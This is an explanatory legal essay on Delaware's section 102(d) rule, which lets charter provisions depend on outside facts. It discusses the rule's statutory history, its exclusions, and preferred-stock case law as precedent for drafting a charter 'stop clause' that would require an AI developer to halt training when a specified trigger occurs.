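# Delaware's rule letting charter provisions depend on outside facts, and its use in an AI stop clause

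## Delaware charters and the text of section 102(d)

Section 102(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), the statute that governs Delaware corporations, lets most provisions of a corporate charter depend on facts outside the charter. A charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the publicly filed document that creates a corporation and sets its basic rules. Under section 102(d), a company can write a charter rule today whose effect depends on a later event, such as a regulator's decision or a year of unusually high revenue.

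An AI developer could use the same device for a stop clause, a charter provision that requires the company to halt specified training or release when a specified condition occurs. The clause needs to depend on an outside fact because nobody drafting a charter today can know what a future model will be able to do. The charter can fix the consequence now and leave later events to supply the trigger, the outside fact that puts the clause into effect.

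### What a charter contains and who can read it

A Delaware corporation begins to exist when its founders file a charter with the state's Secretary of State. Section 102 requires every charter to give the company's name, registered office and purpose, the shares it may issue, and a few other particulars. According to teaching materials on H2O, a platform for free law textbooks, section 102(b) lists optional provisions, many of them about governance. The broadest option is section 102(b)(1), which allows any lawful provision for managing the business and conducting the company's affairs. A stop clause would most naturally go there. Without a stop clause, a charter may describe the company's purpose as any lawful activity, wording that does not limit which models the company trains.

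The Secretary of State permanently keeps a copy of every filed charter as a public record. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) explained in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* that anyone should be able to find out what a charter authorizes, prohibits or limits. He was writing for the Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court that decides most disputes about charters. He also compared issuing a charter to enacting a statute, because the state uses its own power in both cases, and with a charter it uses that power to create an artificial person. In the early days, the Delaware legislature did create each new corporation by passing a special act.

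Under section 104, the term "charter" includes the original filing and any later certificates that amend or supplement it. A reader who wants the current rules therefore needs all of these documents, or a restated version that combines them.

### Bylaws, contracts and the board

The bylaws, a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers, rank below the charter. Section 109(b) forbids any bylaw that conflicts with the law or the charter. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, a dispute over two bylaws that gave the defendants disproportionate voting power, Laster (2015) ranked the DGCL first, the charter second and the bylaws third, and required each lower layer to conform to those above it.

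Bylaws are also much easier to change than a charter. Typically either the board or the stockholders can amend them. According to H2O, stockholders need only a majority of a quorum to do so, while a charter amendment needs a majority of all outstanding shares. A company also doesn't have to file its bylaws with the state. If an AI developer put its stop rule in the bylaws and its charter let directors amend them, the board could delete the rule at a single meeting, and outsiders might never learn of it.

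The board of directors, or officers who answer to it, ordinarily decide whether to train a model and whether to release it. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the business of every corporation under the board's management unless the DGCL or the charter provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for non-specialists, calls this the statute's central mandate and adds that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The exception for charter provisions is wide, since a charter can restrict the board and, under the second sentence of section 141(a), give some of the board's powers to other people.

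The N-able case shows that a restriction on the board may be valid only if it is in the charter. N-able, a software company, separated from its parent SolarWinds in July 2021. Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, the two private equity firms that had controlled SolarWinds, signed a contract with N-able that required their written approval before the company could hire or fire its chief executive, borrow more than $300 million, or make various other decisions normally left to the board. Laster held those approval rights invalid under section 141(a) because they took decisions away from the board and did not appear in the charter. But he upheld a provision that let the same two firms set the number of directors for as long as they together owned at least 40% of the common stock, writing that it was valid because it was in N-able's charter.

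The law on such contracts has since changed. Since August 1, 2024, a new section 122(18) has let corporations make governance contracts of this kind despite section 141(a). Laster had also relied on the Court of Chancery's ruling in *Moelis*, an earlier case about a similar contract, which the Delaware Supreme Court reversed on January 20, 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) gives the ground as laches, meaning that the challenger waited too long to sue. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the justices did not decide whether the contract violated section 141(a).

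A company can now bind its board by contract far more freely than Laster's decision allowed, but the charter still ranks above such contracts. Section 122(18) makes a governance contract unenforceable to the extent that it is contrary to the charter or that its terms would be unlawful in a charter. A general statement in the charter that the board manages the company does not count as a conflict, so a charter meant to override such contracts needs a more specific provision. A flat prohibition on a stated kind of training seems specific enough.

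Putting a provision in the charter does not always make it valid, though. Section 102(b)(1) excludes provisions contrary to Delaware law, and Laster struck down one such provision in N-able's charter. It let the two firms remove directors by their own vote while they held as little as 30% of the voting power, although section 141(k) requires a majority.

### How a company amends its charter

Before a corporation has received any payment for its stock, its incorporators or directors can amend the charter by a simple majority among themselves. After that, section 242 of the Delaware Code takes over, and a company with stockholders has to go through these steps in order:

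1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The stockholders vote, at a special meeting or the next annual one. The amendment needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, plus a majority of any class that has a right to vote separately.
3. The company files a certificate of amendment with the Secretary of State.

The second step requires a majority of the outstanding voting shares, so an absent share has the same effect as a vote against. If a company has 100 million voting shares and the holders of 60 million turn up, the amendment still needs more than 50 million votes in favor. A class of stock gets its own vote if the amendment would change that class's rights for the worse. Because the board has to act first, stockholders cannot amend the charter over the directors' objection, however many shares they own.

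Section 242(d) loosens the voting requirements for some routine charter changes. A company can change its name without asking its stockholders, and a company with exchange-listed shares can usually change the number of shares it may issue if more votes are cast for the change than against it. None of these exceptions covers provisions about how the company conducts its business, so adding a stop clause to an existing charter, or repealing one, would require the full amendment procedure. The charter can also require more than a majority vote, and then only the same larger vote can remove that requirement.

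The Delaware legislature amended section 242 again, effective August 1, 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the change as clarifying the voting standard for amendments to the number of authorized shares. The same legislation amended only two other sections, on dissolution and on the revival of lapsed charters, and did not change section 102(d).

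An amendment normally takes effect on filing. The company may choose a later time, but under section 103(d) that time can be no later than the ninetieth day after filing. A company therefore cannot file an amendment now and have it take effect three years later, when a model passes some test. It can instead file a provision that takes effect at once but whose operation depends on an outside fact, such as the model passing the test.

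### Preferred stock and the certificate of designations

Much of the practice under the outside-fact rule concerns preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks, such as a fixed dividend that the company must pay before any common dividend, or priority in repayment if the company dissolves. The charter can set out those rights, or it can authorize the preferred shares in bulk and leave their terms to the board, which lawyers call blank check authority.

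Suppose a charter authorizes ten million preferred shares on that basis. Two years later the company needs money, and an investor offers to buy one million of them if they pay a 6% dividend. The board adopts a resolution setting the terms of the new series and files it with the Secretary of State in a certificate of designations. Under section 151(g) of the Delaware Code, that filing has the effect of amending the charter. The stockholders do not vote on it, because the charter gave the board this authority in advance. This route covers only the terms of stock, so a general rule about training or releasing models would still have to go through section 242.

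Section 151(a) contains an outside-fact rule for the terms of stock, in nearly the same words as section 102(d). Under that rule, the dividend in the example could follow a published interest rate instead of staying at 6%, as long as the certificate explained how the rate would determine the dividend.

### The four elements of section 102(d)

A short clause about the size of a board is enough to show how the rule works:

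> The board shall have seven directors. If the corporation's audited revenue for any fiscal year exceeds $500 million, the board shall have eight directors from the next annual meeting of stockholders onward.

Section 102(d) has four elements, and the clause has to satisfy each of them.

Section 102(d) applies to "any provision" of the charter except those on a short list, which includes the company's name and the number of shares it may issue. The list does not include the size of the board or provisions under section 102(b)(1), where a stop clause would probably go.

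The board-size example could conflict with section 141(b), under which only a charter amendment can change the number of directors if the charter fixes it. The clause should survive, because the charter already fixes both numbers and nobody alters its text when revenue passes $500 million. N-able's charter went further by leaving the number to two stockholders, and Laster upheld it. But section 102(d) does not override the rest of the DGCL. A provision that depends on an outside fact has to be lawful whatever that fact turns out to be, so this clause must be lawful with both seven directors and eight.

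Next, the provision must depend on a fact. The statute defines the term broadly to cover any event, including "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". Revenue above $500 million plainly qualifies, as would a central bank's decision to raise interest rates or a finding by the company's own board. The inclusion of determinations is the most useful part of the definition for a stop clause, because whether a model has some dangerous ability is often a matter of expert judgment, and the charter can depend on that judgment itself. Although the definition is open-ended, Laster held in the N-able case that the provisions of a private agreement are not facts.

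The fact must also be "ascertainable outside such instrument", meaning outside the charter. The DGCL does not define "ascertainable". In ordinary English it means that somebody can find the thing out, and in the example anyone with the audited accounts can do so. That is why the clause refers to audited revenue for a fiscal year. A clause that depended on whether the company had become "very successful" would give people nothing definite to look up. But the wording does not require the fact to be public, or to exist when the company files the charter. The accounts of a private company may be confidential, and revenue may not pass $500 million for a decade, or ever.

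Finally, the charter must state how the fact operates on the provision, and the statement must be "clearly and explicitly set forth therein". The fact can come from elsewhere, but the text specifying what happens when it occurs has to be in the public filing. In the example, that text specifies what level of revenue matters, how many directors the board will then have, and from what date. It also makes one year above the threshold enough, so the eighth seat stays even if revenue later falls back. By contrast, if a clause made the size of the board "subject to the corporation's revenue", a stockholder who knew the exact revenue still couldn't tell how many directors to elect.

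## Origins of the rule and the provisions it excludes

Most of the wording of section 102(d) predates the section by thirty years. Delaware lawyers drafted it for merger agreements, and the legislature later extended it to the terms of stock and then to the rest of the charter, with a few exclusions. These include provisions on how long the company exists and when its directors are personally liable, so a drafter cannot rely on section 102(d) for a stop clause that dissolves the company or exposes its board to damages when a trigger occurs.

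### From merger agreements to the terms of stock

A merger agreement usually sets an exchange ratio, the number of the buyer's shares that a stockholder of the other company will get for each old share. Share prices can change between signing and closing, which may be months apart. To deal with this, the Delaware State Bar Association's *Commentary On Legislative Proposals For The 127th General Assembly* (1974) proposed adding a sentence to section 251(b) that would let any term of the agreement depend on outside facts, provided that the agreement "clearly and expressly" set out how those facts would operate.

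Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $30 in its own stock for each share of the target, valuing that stock at its average market price over the ten trading days before closing. Each target share becomes 0.5 of a buyer share if the average is $60, or 0.6 if it is $50. The target's stockholders know the formula when they vote, but not the ratio. The bar committee's commentary stressed that because the agreement goes to the stockholders, it has to show them the "precise way" in which outside facts will affect the terms.

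The committee presented the sentence as a clarification, not a new power, writing that the amendment would "make clear" that merger terms could depend on outside facts. It described most of its 1974 proposals as spelling out existing law. In the same package, it proposed letting companies file a short certificate instead of the full merger agreement, partly so that a private company could keep the price confidential. Since the public might never see the agreement, the requirement of a clear statement protected the stockholders who would vote on it. Charters are always public, so nearly the same words in a charter protect anyone who looks up the filing.

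In 1983 the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 and Title 8* added a matching sentence to section 151(a) for the voting powers, preferences and other rights of any class or series of stock, whether those terms appear in the charter or in a board resolution. The act contains no explanation for the change, but a plausible reason is that companies wanted to sell preferred stock whose dividend followed market interest rates.

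### Decisions become facts

Neither the 1974 proposal nor the 1983 act defined "facts". A market price plainly was one, but it was less clear whether a banker's valuation or a decision by the company's own board would count. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Section 151, Delaware Code* (1994) resolved this for stock. Its one operative sentence defines facts to include both, and section 102(d) now repeats that definition.

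Two years later, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, effective July 1, 1996, extended the definition to eight sections on mergers. It also added both the outside-fact rule and the definition to a ninth, section 253, which covers mergers between a parent company and its subsidiary and had lacked the rule. Laster described the change to section 251 as a response to *Jackson v. Turnbull*, a 1994 case in which the court rejected a merger price left to a third party. Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024) shows that section 251(b) still contains the older sentence, followed by the 1996 definition.

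By then a banker's finding could set a dividend or the price in a merger. The DGCL had no equivalent rule for other charter provisions, including those limiting what business the company could conduct.

### Section 102(d) in 2004 and since

The Delaware General Assembly filled that gap with another act titled *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which created section 102(d), effective August 1, 2004. The new subsection included the definition of facts from the start. It required the charter to set out the effect of a fact "clearly and explicitly", where the older sections used "clearly and expressly", and it began with a list of exclusions that the older sections did not have.

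Lawyers described the change in two ways. According to FindLaw's *Summary of 2004 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, section 102(d) "clarifies" that charter provisions may depend on outside facts, consistent with the earlier rules on stock and mergers. Cooley's *2004 Delaware Code Amendments*, a law firm's note to clients, called the concept new for every charter provision other than stock terms. The difference could matter for a provision adopted before August 2004, which would have stronger legal support if the subsection only confirmed existing law. A stop clause written today has statutory support under either description.

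The only substantive change to the text since then concerns nonstock corporations, which have members instead of stockholders and so have no share numbers to exclude. Meanwhile, the legislature has used the same phrase about ascertainable facts in other sections of the DGCL. Laster listed fifteen, including those on issuing stock and stock options.

The recent rounds of amendments left the rule alone. The State of Delaware's *2025 Amendments to Delaware Corporate Laws* lists two acts that amended the DGCL that year:

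- Senate Bill 21 changed sections 144 and 220, which deal with transactions involving interested directors or controlling stockholders and with stockholders' access to company records, according to Mondaq's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents*.
- Senate Bill 95, enacted as the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, did amend section 102, but only subsection (f), which limits a charter's power to make stockholders pay legal fees.

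House Bill 353, the Delaware General Assembly's 2026 *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, made that year's changes to section 242 but did not amend section 102. Wolters Kluwer (2026) names a second act from that year, House Bill 400. The Delaware Code's list of acts amending section 102 ends with Senate Bill 95.

### What the legislature excluded

The table shows which required provisions in section 102(a) and optional provisions in section 102(b) can depend on an outside fact under section 102(d).

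| Paragraph | Subject | Outside fact allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Company's name | No |
| (a)(2) | Registered office and agent | No |
| (a)(3) | Business or purposes | Yes |
| (a)(4) | Classes, number and par value of shares | No |
| (a)(4) | Rights and restrictions attached to shares | Yes |
| (a)(5) | Incorporators | No |
| (a)(6) | Initial directors, where the charter must name them | No |
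| (b)(1) | Management of the business; powers of the company, directors and stockholders | Yes |
| (b)(2) | Compromises with creditors or stockholders | No |
| (b)(3) | Stockholders' rights to buy newly issued shares | Yes |
| (b)(4) | Votes larger than the DGCL requires | Yes |
| (b)(5) | Limit on the company's duration | No |
| (b)(6) | Stockholders' liability for the company's debts | Yes |
| (b)(7) | Limits on directors' and officers' liability | No |

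The 2004 act does not explain these choices. The reasons below are inferences, mostly from how the DGCL treats each subject elsewhere.

The state and the public need to know a company's name, registered office and founders to identify the company and reach it. A new name has to be distinguishable from the others on the Secretary of State's records, which the Secretary of State can check only if the name is known at filing. The registered office is the address of the agent who accepts legal papers for the company, so anyone who wants to sue the company needs a definite address. The incorporators and any initial directors named in the charter have to get the company started. If their identity depended on a later event, there might be nobody with authority to act until it happened.

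**Shares.** Delaware charges corporations an annual franchise tax, and each company's tax report must state how many shares its charter authorizes and their par value, the minimum price at which the company may issue them. A company that changes its authorized stock during the year calculates a separate tax for each period and adds them together, under tax provisions the Delaware General Assembly amended in 2025. If the number of shares depended on an outside fact, the state could no longer find it in its own files. Stockholders also have an interest in the number, because new shares can dilute their holdings and section 242 normally gives them a vote before the company authorizes more.

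Section 102(b)(2) lets a charter include a procedure for settling with creditors or stockholders. A Delaware court can call a meeting of the group concerned, and a settlement binds the whole group if a majority in number, holding three-fourths of the value, agrees and the court approves. With ten creditors owed $100 million in total, at least six, together holding at least $75 million of the debt, would have to agree. The statute supplies the clause and requires companies that include it to use it "in haec verba", meaning in those exact words, so they cannot add a condition.

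**Duration.** A corporation exists forever unless its charter limits its life "to a specified date". Under section 275(f), as the Delaware General Assembly amended it in 2026, the company must file a certificate of dissolution within the 90 days before that date, but its existence ends on the date even if nobody files. A certificate of good standing, the state's confirmation that a company is in order, has no force if the state issues it after that date. If a company's life could end on a finding instead, lenders and customers who had not heard about the finding could not protect themselves.

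**Directors' and officers' liability.** Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter shield directors and officers from paying damages for some breaches of duty, such as carelessness. The shield cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, and it does not protect officers against claims brought by or on behalf of the company. It also cannot cover anything done before it took effect, and repealing it normally leaves earlier conduct protected. Suppose a charter withdrew the shield once an outside evaluator found a model dangerous. If the board approved a training run in March and the evaluator reported the danger in June, the directors could not have known in March whether they were risking their own money, and a court might later have to decide whether the June finding applied to the March decision.

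### Where a stop clause can go

Section 102(d) leaves a drafter two natural places for a stop clause: the purpose clause under section 102(a)(3), and a provision under section 102(b)(1) limiting the powers of the company and its directors. Even a charter with a broad purpose can add "express limitations", so the purpose clause could exclude training models above a stated size once the trigger occurs. A provision under section 102(b)(1) could instead forbid the board to authorize such training after the trigger. This looks like the better fit because it applies directly to the directors, who would make the decision. A charter could use both, but the two provisions would have to describe the halt in closely matching terms, or the company could exploit the difference.

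Voting requirements can also depend on outside facts. A charter could allow an ordinary majority to amend the stop clause before the trigger and require 80% of the voting shares afterwards, when the commercial pressure to repeal it would probably be greatest. If stockholders saw the trigger coming, an ordinary majority could still repeal the clause beforehand.

Dissolution is a different matter. Consider this provision:

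> The corporation shall cease to exist on the date on which the designated evaluator finds that one of the corporation's models can build a biological weapon without human help.

A stop clause that ends the company's existence on an evaluator's finding limits the company's duration, so section 102(d) does not support it. The subsection does not expressly declare such a provision void, and a company might argue that it needs no permission if the 2004 act only clarified existing law. That argument looks weak because section 102(b)(5) separately requires a specified date, and the evaluator's finding could come on any day or never. The neighboring paragraph on stockholders' liability for debts allows "specified conditions", which suggests that the legislature would have mentioned conditions in section 102(b)(5) if it had wanted to allow them.

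A charter could set a fixed end date, such as December 31, 2035, and let the stockholders extend it by amendment if they were satisfied with the company's safety record. Alternatively, it could require the board to meet and consider dissolution after the evaluator's finding. That provision would regulate the board's conduct under section 102(b)(1), and the company would continue unless the directors and stockholders approved dissolution in the usual way. It is much less certain that a charter could compel the directors to approve dissolution, because the DGCL ordinarily gives them the first decision. For most stop clauses, a halt is the more direct remedy, because dissolving a company does not destroy its models and a buyer could continue training them.

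A drafter who wants directors to face personal liability for ignoring a halt has a similar problem. The charter cannot rely on section 102(d) to remove their protection when the trigger occurs. It can omit the protection from the beginning, but directors could then owe damages for careless decisions that have nothing to do with AI safety. It might instead grant a narrower protection that never covers training in breach of the stop clause. Its wording would not change after the trigger, but a director could still argue that it depends indirectly on an outside fact, through the stop clause. The drafter may not need this exception for the worst cases, since directors who knowingly defied a halt would probably be acting in bad faith, which no charter can excuse.

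The exclusion for share numbers matters if the stop clause is meant to shift control of the company. Suppose the founders want an independent safety trust to gain a majority of the votes when the trigger occurs. The charter cannot authorize 50 million extra shares for the trust only if the trigger occurs, but it can authorize them from the start and make their voting rights depend on the trigger.

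## Outside facts in preferred-stock and voting terms

A safety trust that gained voting power when a trigger occurred would rely on section 151(a), which lets the terms of stock depend on outside facts. Companies have used outside facts to set dividends, convert or buy back shares, and count votes. Investors have fought over many of these clauses in court with a lot of money at stake, so the decisions give a good idea of which wording holds up and where wording fails.

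### Dividends that follow a market rate

Under section 151(c) of the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* (2024), preferred stock pays dividends at whatever rates and on whatever conditions its terms state. A floating dividend needs a formula, as in this made-up clause:

> Each share has a stated value of $25 and earns a yearly dividend on that value equal to the three-month benchmark rate plus 3 percentage points. The benchmark rate for each quarter is the one published on the second business day before the quarter begins. The corporation shall pay the dividend in quarterly installments.

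If the benchmark is 4%, the dividend is 7% of $25, or $1.75 a year, and each quarterly payment is about 44 cents. If the benchmark is 5% at the next reading, the payment rises to 50 cents. The certificate of designations stays the same, and any holder can check the amount by looking up the published rate. The clause has to name a day for reading the rate because the benchmark may move daily. Otherwise, the company could pick the day with the lowest rate.

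The formula stops working if the benchmark disappears, as LIBOR did. LIBOR reflected the rates at which major banks borrowed from each other, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and regulators phased it out in 2023. Dividend terms that used it then needed a fallback, a rule for finding the rate another way.

PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust sold two series of such shares in 2017. PennyMac is a Maryland real estate investment trust, so section 151(a) does not govern its shares, but a Delaware corporation could have used the same terms. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Court says a fixed rate can replace LIBOR in first-ever ruling* (2026), the Series A shares paid a fixed 8.125% a year and the Series B shares 8%. Both were due to switch to three-month LIBOR plus a margin in 2024, but LIBOR had ended months earlier.

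PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust's terms listed three fallbacks, and the company used the last one, which carries over the dividend rate from the previous period. Because that rate was fixed, PennyMac announced in August 2023 that both series would keep their fixed rates instead of moving to a floating rate. Each period's rate is copied from the one before, so this seemingly temporary fallback can apply for as long as the shares exist.

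Holders said in the suit that they were losing a lot of money because the Series A dividend would have reached about 11.19% by March 2024 if it had been based on SOFR, the Federal Reserve's chosen replacement for LIBOR. An investor with 1,000 shares at $25 each would have received $2,797.50 a year at that rate, against $2,031.25 at the frozen rate of 8.125%. If market rates fell far enough, though, holders would receive more at the frozen rate.

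The legal dispute was mostly about a federal statute, the LIBOR Act of 2022. The Act moves existing contracts to SOFR unless they contain an acceptable fallback, according to the court staff's summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Verthelyi v. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust* (2026). PennyMac's later disclosures describe a June 2024 complaint in which a holder, Roberto Verthelyi, argued that a fixed rate could not lawfully replace a floating one and that the switch was unfair under California law. Kessler Topaz's *PennyMac Investor Class Action Investigation*, a law firm's notice to shareholders, suggested a different claim for breach of contract, on the theory that the company also owed holders the promised margin, which the fixed rate left out.

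Berman Tabacco (2025), one of the firms representing the holders, reported in March 2025 that the district court had refused to dismiss the case. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on August 19, 2026. According to Mortgage Professional America, the judges relied on the Act's definition of a replacement, which covers "a benchmark, or an interest rate or dividend rate", and a fixed dividend rate fits those words. The judges also rejected the unfairness claim, partly because the Act overrides conflicting state law, but sent the case back so that both sides could raise any remaining arguments about the fallback. So far, the third fallback has worked in that it gave the company a definite rate and survived the main challenge, though it turned a floating dividend into a fixed one.

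If an AI developer's chosen evaluator closed, no statute like the LIBOR Act would supply a replacement. A fallback copied from PennyMac's terms would keep the evaluator's last result in force, so a company whose models had passed the evaluator's last tests would never have to halt.

### Conversion on a public offering or a vote

Section 151(e) lets stock convert into another class at the holder's option, at the company's option, or "upon the happening of a specified event". A public offering is an obvious choice, since investors in a private company usually want common stock once they can sell it on an exchange. A charter could convert all preferred shares when the company completes an offering that raises at least $50 million at a price of at least $10 a share. An offering of $60 million at $9 a share would leave the preferred stock in place because the price is too low.

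The event can also be a vote of the preferred holders. Business Law Today, a magazine for business lawyers, describes such clauses as common and warns that a minority investor can lose its special rights through them. That happened to Greenmont Capital Partners, an investor in the gluten-free bakery Mary's Gone Crackers.

In 2007 Greenmont paid $1 million for five million shares of the bakery's Series B preferred stock. The charter gave Series B holders a separate vote on twelve kinds of action, including any charter amendment and any action that "alters or changes" their special rights. Another provision converted all Series A and Series B preferred stock into common stock if holders of 51% of the combined preferred shares chose to convert.

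The charter authorized 15,028,444 Series A shares and 12,449,071 Series B shares. If all of them were outstanding, conversion would require the votes of about 14.01 million shares, which Series A holders could supply without Series B. By 2012 Greenmont owned 7,430,503 Series B shares, more than 59% of the number authorized. That was enough to block any vote of Series B alone, but not the combined vote of both series.

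In February 2012 the company asked for consent only from holders who had indicated they would support conversion, so it didn't ask Greenmont. It reached 51% consent on February 17. Later that day the board voted to remove the preferred-stock provisions from the charter and filed the amended version with the state.

Greenmont sued, arguing that an action that eliminated its special rights must have altered them. Parsons (2012) ruled for the company in *Greenmont Capital Partners v. Mary's Gone Crackers*. He reasoned that automatic conversion had been a term of Series B from the beginning, so using it carried out the terms rather than changing them. He also noted that the drafters had expressly given Series B a vote on changes to the number of authorized shares but not on conversion.

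The rest of the case depended on the order of events. Conversion took effect as soon as the 51% consented, without any further action by the holders. When the board amended the charter a few hours later, no Series B shares existed, so nobody could exercise the Series B vote. The former holders had no class vote under section 242 either, because that section gives the vote only to holders of outstanding shares.

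A stop clause could fail in a similar way. The charter might require a safety trust's consent to amend the clause but also provide that the clause expires if a majority of stockholders declares it unnecessary. A court following Parsons would probably let the stockholders end the clause without the trust's consent, since the expiry was already one of its terms. The trust would need an express veto over that declaration too.

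### Redemption required or barred by an outside event

In a redemption, a company buys back its own shares on terms set in advance. Section 151(b) allows this at the company's option, at the holders' option, or when a specified event happens. Afterward, the company must normally still have at least one share outstanding with full voting powers.

The charter of Morgan Joseph, an investment bank, used several events at once. It required the company to redeem its Series A preferred stock at $100 a share on the earliest of these:

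- July 1, 2011;
- a merger after which the existing stockholders no longer held a majority of the votes;
- a sale of all or substantially all the company's assets;
- an initial public offering;
- a transaction that let holders exchange their shares for certain publicly registered securities.

A separate provision let holders ask for redemption earlier if the company had "Excess Cash", which required its book value to exceed its operating expenses by at least 200%. A company with operating expenses of $10 million would need a book value of at least $30 million. The provision on how to carry out redemptions mentioned Excess Cash again in a passage that covered both kinds of redemption.

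Morgan Joseph merged with another bank in December 2010, six months before the fixed date. Some Series A holders rejected the new shares they were offered and asked the court to determine the fair value of their old ones. The company argued that even the July 2011 redemption depended on Excess Cash, which it would probably not have had. Strine (2012) disagreed in *Shiftan v. Morgan Joseph Holdings, Inc*, because the section on automatic redemption listed its own events and did not mention Excess Cash. He added that if the charter had been ambiguous, he would have reached the same result from the company's marketing materials, which presented July 1, 2011 as a maturity date. He also held that the coming redemption counted toward the shares' value, because the charter required it and it was not speculative.

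Even when a trigger has clearly occurred, the result is not guaranteed if a second fact limits what the company can do. The preferred holders of ThoughtWorks, a technology consultancy, bought their shares in 2000 and could demand cash for them after five years, but only from "funds legally available". They first did so in 2005. Laster found that the company did not have the cash and could not obtain it. A stop clause with a similar escape, such as a duty to halt "to the extent commercially practicable", would probably lead to a similar dispute after the trigger.

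An outside fact can also forbid redemption. The Delaware Supreme Court considered such a case in *Bicoastal*, its most detailed decision on section 151(a). Mesa, an investment partnership, had put $150 million into a takeover of the Singer Company. This consisted of a $147.9 million loan, $1 million for 1,000 preferred shares, and $1.1 million for common stock. Bicoastal, the company that resulted from the takeover, had to repay the loan and redeem the preferred shares.

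Three provisions worked together to protect Mesa:

1. The charter barred Bicoastal from redeeming the preferred shares without Mesa's consent if doing so would violate a covenant in "any contract, agreement, obligation or guarantee".
2. The loan terms prohibited Bicoastal from redeeming any stock until it had repaid the loan.
3. The charter let Mesa elect a majority of the board if Bicoastal failed "for any reason" to redeem the preferred shares by the deadline.

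The redemption price was $1 million, but about $73 million of the loan was still outstanding. Bicoastal therefore had to find about $74 million by July 1, 1989, or risk losing control of its board.

Bicoastal missed the deadline. A federal court had already barred it from selling assets outside the ordinary course of business while the government sued it for fraud, and in November 1989 it filed for bankruptcy. Ten days later it offered to redeem the preferred shares with a third party's money, but not to repay the loan. Mesa refused. A settlement then gave Bicoastal until the end of 1990 to redeem the shares and repay the loan. When it failed again, Mesa elected three directors.

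Bicoastal objected that the ban on redemption depended on a legal conclusion, whether a payment would breach the loan terms, and not on a fact. Christie (1991), in *In Re Bicoastal Corp*, rejected this because the company could find the answer by reading the loan terms. Other creditors and stockholders could read them too, in public filings or by using the stockholders' right to inspect company records. Laster later described the clause's input as a simple choice between breach and no breach.

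The company also complained that the charter was too vague because it referred to "any contract" without naming one. Christie called it "entirely impractical" to list every present and future contract, and held that the clause gave everyone enough notice that other agreements might block redemption. Christie also found it irrelevant that Mesa and Bicoastal could later change the loan, because the charter's words would stay the same.

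Finally, Bicoastal argued that the court order had made it impossible to redeem on time. But the charter gave Mesa its voting right if redemption failed "for any reason", so the cause was irrelevant. The same wording is useful in a stop clause. If the charter requires a developer to halt when it fails to deliver a safety report by a set date "for any reason", the developer can't avoid halting by blaming a contractor or a confidentiality order.

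*Bicoastal* gives drafters wide latitude, but its reasoning depends partly on people being able to see the documents. The loan terms were available in public filings. An AI evaluator's report might be confidential, held only by the company and the evaluator, and a court could be less comfortable with a clause that depended on its contents.

A clause can also name the right trigger but bind too few companies. Business Law Today gives the example of *Sunstates*, a 2001 case about a charter that barred the company from buying back its shares while it owed preferred dividends. The company's subsidiaries bought the shares instead, and the Court of Chancery held that the ban did not cover them because the charter did not mention subsidiaries. A stop clause that forbids only "the corporation" to train a model could likewise leave its subsidiaries free to train one.

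### Redemption of an unsuitable holder's shares

Casino companies need a government license, and regulators may refuse one because of who owns the stock. Under Section 151(b)(2), if a license depends on stockholders having certain qualifications, the company's charter can allow it to redeem shares "to the extent necessary" to keep the license or get it back. The provision also covers government franchises and membership in a national securities exchange.

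A clause in a casino company's charter might look like this:

> If a gaming authority finds a stockholder unsuitable, or the board determines in good faith that a stockholder's ownership will cause the corporation to lose a gaming license, the corporation may redeem that stockholder's shares at the lower of the price the stockholder paid and the market price on the date of the finding or determination.

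The first trigger is a determination by a regulator, and the second is a determination by the board. Under Section 151(b), the charter can set the redemption price, and a formula like this one stops an unsuitable investor from making a profit. If the investor had bought one million shares at $20 and they were now worth $30, the company could redeem them for $20 million instead of $30 million.

The words "to the extent necessary" may limit how many shares the company can redeem. Suppose the rules require a finding of suitability only for holders of more than 5%, and an investor who cannot be found suitable has 8 million of the company's 100 million shares. Redeeming 3 million would leave the investor with 5 million out of 97 million, still slightly above 5%. Because each redemption also shrinks the total, the company would have to redeem about 3.16 million. If the regulator insisted that the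 investor own nothing, the company could redeem all 8 million.

The board's determination is the riskier trigger. Directors might act on a suspicion, well before the license is in real danger, and the investor could then argue that redemption was not necessary to save it. The company might answer that it did not need section 151(b)(2), since the general rule in section 151(b) already permits redemption when a specified event happens. Section 151(b)(2) matters most where redemption would leave no shares with full voting powers, because it allows an exception to the general rule that forbids this. A casino company with thousands of other stockholders would rarely face that problem.

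The gaming provision is probably the closest precedent in stock terms for a stop clause that depends on a regulator. The gaming authority applies its own suitability rules, and the charter adds a separate consequence that the authority didn't have to approve. An AI developer's charter could similarly require a halt when a government institute finds a model dangerous, even if the institute has no power to order one.

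### Votes that depend on the holder

Section 212(a) of the Delaware Code gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Three companies replaced this default with formulas based on how much stock a person owned, how long they had owned it, and who they were, and courts upheld each company's formula.

The Providence and Worcester Company, a small New England railroad, had voting rules dating from 1844 that based a stockholder's votes on the size of the holding. A stockholder had one vote for each of the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares beyond that. Someone with 1,050 shares therefore had 100 votes, 50 for the first 50 shares and 50 for the remaining 1,000. The charter also said that nobody could vote on more than a quarter of the company's shares.

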